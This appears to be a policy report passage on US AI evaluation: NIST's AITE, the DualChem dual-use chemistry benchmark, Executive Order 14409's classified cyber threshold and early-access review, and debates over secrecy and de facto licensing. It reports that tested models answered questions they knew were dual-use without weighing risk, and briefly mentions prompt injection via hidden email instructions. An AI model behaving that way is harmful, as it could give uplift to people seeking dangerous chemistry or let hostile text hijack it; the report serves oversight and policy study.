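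NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* warn users not to expect similar results on new data or tasks, and state that a good result is not an endorsement. A model that recognises events in video well might still be bad at reading X-rays. AITE measures only task performance, so it cannot show whether a model is fair or could help someone make a weapon.

### DualChem

DualChem, a benchmark released on 28 October 2026, concentrates on "dual-use" chemistry, where the same answer could support legitimate research or harmful activity. The American company Scale AI developed it under a research agreement with CAISI. According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), government experts helped set its scope and choose the categories of questions.

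Experts selected the benchmark's 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Sehwag gives the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, a process someone could use to make a good or a bad material. Earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easier for a model to recognise and refuse.

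Scale tested about 30 models. They typically answered around 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models' judgements of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as dual-use, it usually answered it. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

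Refusing every dual-use question would also be a mistake, because a chemist may need the answer to develop a new medicine. More worryingly, the models did not seem to weigh risks against benefits at all.

The accuracy figures alone do not measure uplift. If novices can answer 60% of a set of questions with an internet search and 67% with a model, the model adds seven percentage points. If they can answer only 10% without the model, it adds 57 points. An accurate answer may also be of little use to someone who lacks the necessary chemicals or laboratory skills.

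Scale also keeps its questions private. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose the subject and must make any policy decisions itself. He added that Scale could build similar tests in other fields. Scale sells testing services, so it has a commercial interest in doing so.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could exploit flaws in major operating systems and applications without human help. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the company had shared the model with 50 organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. The White House opposed giving it to another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone.

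On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. **A classified benchmark.** Officials develop secret tests of models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. **A threshold.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the protection of government secrets, determines the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director must first consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.
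3. **An inquiry.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. **Early access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose organisations that may use the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

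Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a few banks and power companies on 1 October, the government could get it as early as 1 September. The public might not get it until November. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could give the government only a week.

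The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold, although CAISI might still examine it under its own agreements. Models that cross the threshold are not banned. The White House wants organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities to have access to some covered models, which they could use to find weaknesses in their own computers.

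The Treasury, the Department of Defense (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security lead the work under section 3 of the order. NIST, which has years of experience testing AI, is only consulted. Gizmodo describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should learn about the reviews.

The final part of section 3 rules out reading the section as authority for a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limit applies only to section 3 and does not change officials' powers under other laws, such as export controls. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials began to treat the voluntary process as compulsory.

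### The June restrictions

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. The models became unavailable to Americans too, since a company that cannot check every user's nationality has little choice but to withdraw a model completely.

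Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Before that, the government worked with the company to strengthen their security, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

While those models were unavailable, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. After the administration approved a broad release, OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. Later in July, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

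### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. It would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials discussed the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details, and that the executive order does not require the government to publish them.

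Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Companies can submit closed models, whose weights they do not publish, for review under agreed security terms. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Open models are harder to control because nobody can recall every downloaded copy. The framework therefore does little about a Chinese company that publishes a model with the same hacking capabilities as Mythos 5. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that there is a "huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones.

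The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* says that, judging by the leaks, the framework leaves out many core AI safety concerns. This criticism is hard to assess without the framework's text, but it is consistent with the order's exclusive focus on cyber capabilities.

The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In early November, the news site The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Leong's *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that technology executives signed a voluntary framework for self-regulation at the end of September. The public cannot learn from that commitment how the NSA decides which models are covered.

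### Voluntary cooperation or licensing

The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research agency, concluded in July that the order expands voluntary oversight while "stopping short of formal licensing". On this reading, companies cooperate in return for benefits such as closer help with security from defence agencies. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy similarly described the framework to Axios as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism".

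Participation is voluntary, and developers that expect a bad result have the strongest reason to refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers don't take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the process is voluntary in name only. He acknowledges that no single step amounts to licensing, but says the government now determines the standards, who gets early access and when the public can use a model. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other developers can hardly treat an official request as optional. Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but others with different politics have reached similar conclusions. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the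 political risk company Stratfor, warns that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calls the order a mistake that prepares for a licensing regime, and notes that an earlier draft had a 90-day review period.

The licensing interpretation better explains the events of June and July. Two weeks after the government restricted a competitor's models, OpenAI delayed a general release that it wanted, then went ahead once officials agreed. Whether this has become a lasting system is less certain, because one withdrawal and one delayed release are a small sample and the framework that might settle the question is secret. No federal law generally forbids developers from releasing a new model without asking the government.

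In some respects, an informal system is worse for developers than an open licensing law. A licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal. A company that receives an informal request has to guess what will happen if it refuses.

Conner also worries about favouritism. The administration has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over its designation of the company as a "supply chain risk". He suggests that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company's model to benefit a competitor. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

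He proposes that Congress give the government an explicit power to restrict a model temporarily. Officials would have to disclose each use of this power, companies could challenge the decision in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. This is a sensible compromise because the government needs some way to act when it learns of an urgent danger, while the developer and the public need to know the rules in advance.

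### Secrecy and outside assessors

The White House has given no public reason for keeping the framework secret, but there are good reasons to hide parts of the testing. If developers knew the test questions, they could train their models on them. Detailed results might also show criminals which models are best at particular attacks. Developers also want to protect trade secrets, and the order provides for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property.

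These reasons apply much more to test questions and detailed results than to the procedure. Publishing the steps in a review, the deadlines and the way to contest a decision would not help anyone carry out a cyberattack. Test material and procedure can be handled separately, as in AITE, where NIST keeps the data secret but publishes its rules, metrics and scores.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the White House's decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so they cannot find out how the government judges the models they build. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers and whether it bans developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a ban could affect AISI, which also needs early access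 to American models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, as it reads the order, the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The paper proposes that the Department of Defense appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the evaluations. These centres work mainly for the government and already have secure facilities. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The government already uses outside assessors in a similar way when it authorises cloud services.

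These centres do not depend on AI developers for money, so they avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. But many depend on the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA. They would therefore be better placed to catch technical errors than to resist political pressure. An assessor with a different sponsor would be more independent but might take longer to obtain the necessary clearances. The extra step would also use up some of the 30 days.

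The Federation of American Scientists also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. For example, a regional power company might qualify because it runs an essential service and has staff who can repair the flaws a model finds. If the criteria were public, a rejected company could see what it lacked, and outsiders could check whether officials were favouring their friends. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the classified benchmark.

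### Threshold tests and trustworthiness profiles

The NSA's test and a trustworthiness profile answer different questions:

| | Trustworthiness profile | Threshold test under the executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this system work well enough, without unacceptable harm, in its intended use? | Are this model's cyber capabilities above a set level? |
| What assessors examine | The whole system, including its users and setting | The model, whatever its intended use |
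| Number of dimensions | Several, with a separate result for each | One |
| Meaning of a high capability score | The system is good at its job | The model may be dangerous |
| Who sets the limits | Usually the developer or buyer | The NSA director |
| Who sees the result | The buyer or auditor, and sometimes the public | Officials and, where appropriate, developers and researchers |
| Possible consequence | Someone buys, changes or rejects the system | The government and trusted partners get early access |

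Suppose the triage assistant runs on a small model that cannot hack anything. The model would fall far below the NSA's threshold, but the assistant would still miss 8% of urgent patients aged 80 or over and 3% of younger ones. The hospital would have good reason to reject the software for older patients, even though the NSA's result would be correct.

Conversely, a company could build an appointment-booking agent on a model that crosses the threshold. The agent might be accurate, fair and easy for staff to stop, with access only to the hospital's calendar. It could earn high bands on every dimension of a profile, because the tests examine how it books appointments. They would not reveal that someone who stole the underlying model could use it to attack the hospital's network.

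The two results can also change independently. If the agent's developer switches to a model with better programming skills, the new model may cross the threshold without being any better at booking appointments. If the developer instead changes the instructions and gives the agent access to patients' records, the privacy risk rises but the model's hacking ability stays the same. EU law makes a similar distinction, with a code of practice for the most capable models and other requirements for high-risk systems.

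Some evidence is useful for both purposes. If government testers find that hidden instructions in an email can easily take control of a model, a hospital should know this before it lets an agent based on that model read patients' messages. CAISI could share such findings without publishing the attacks, for example by naming the affected versions and the permissions that make them risky.
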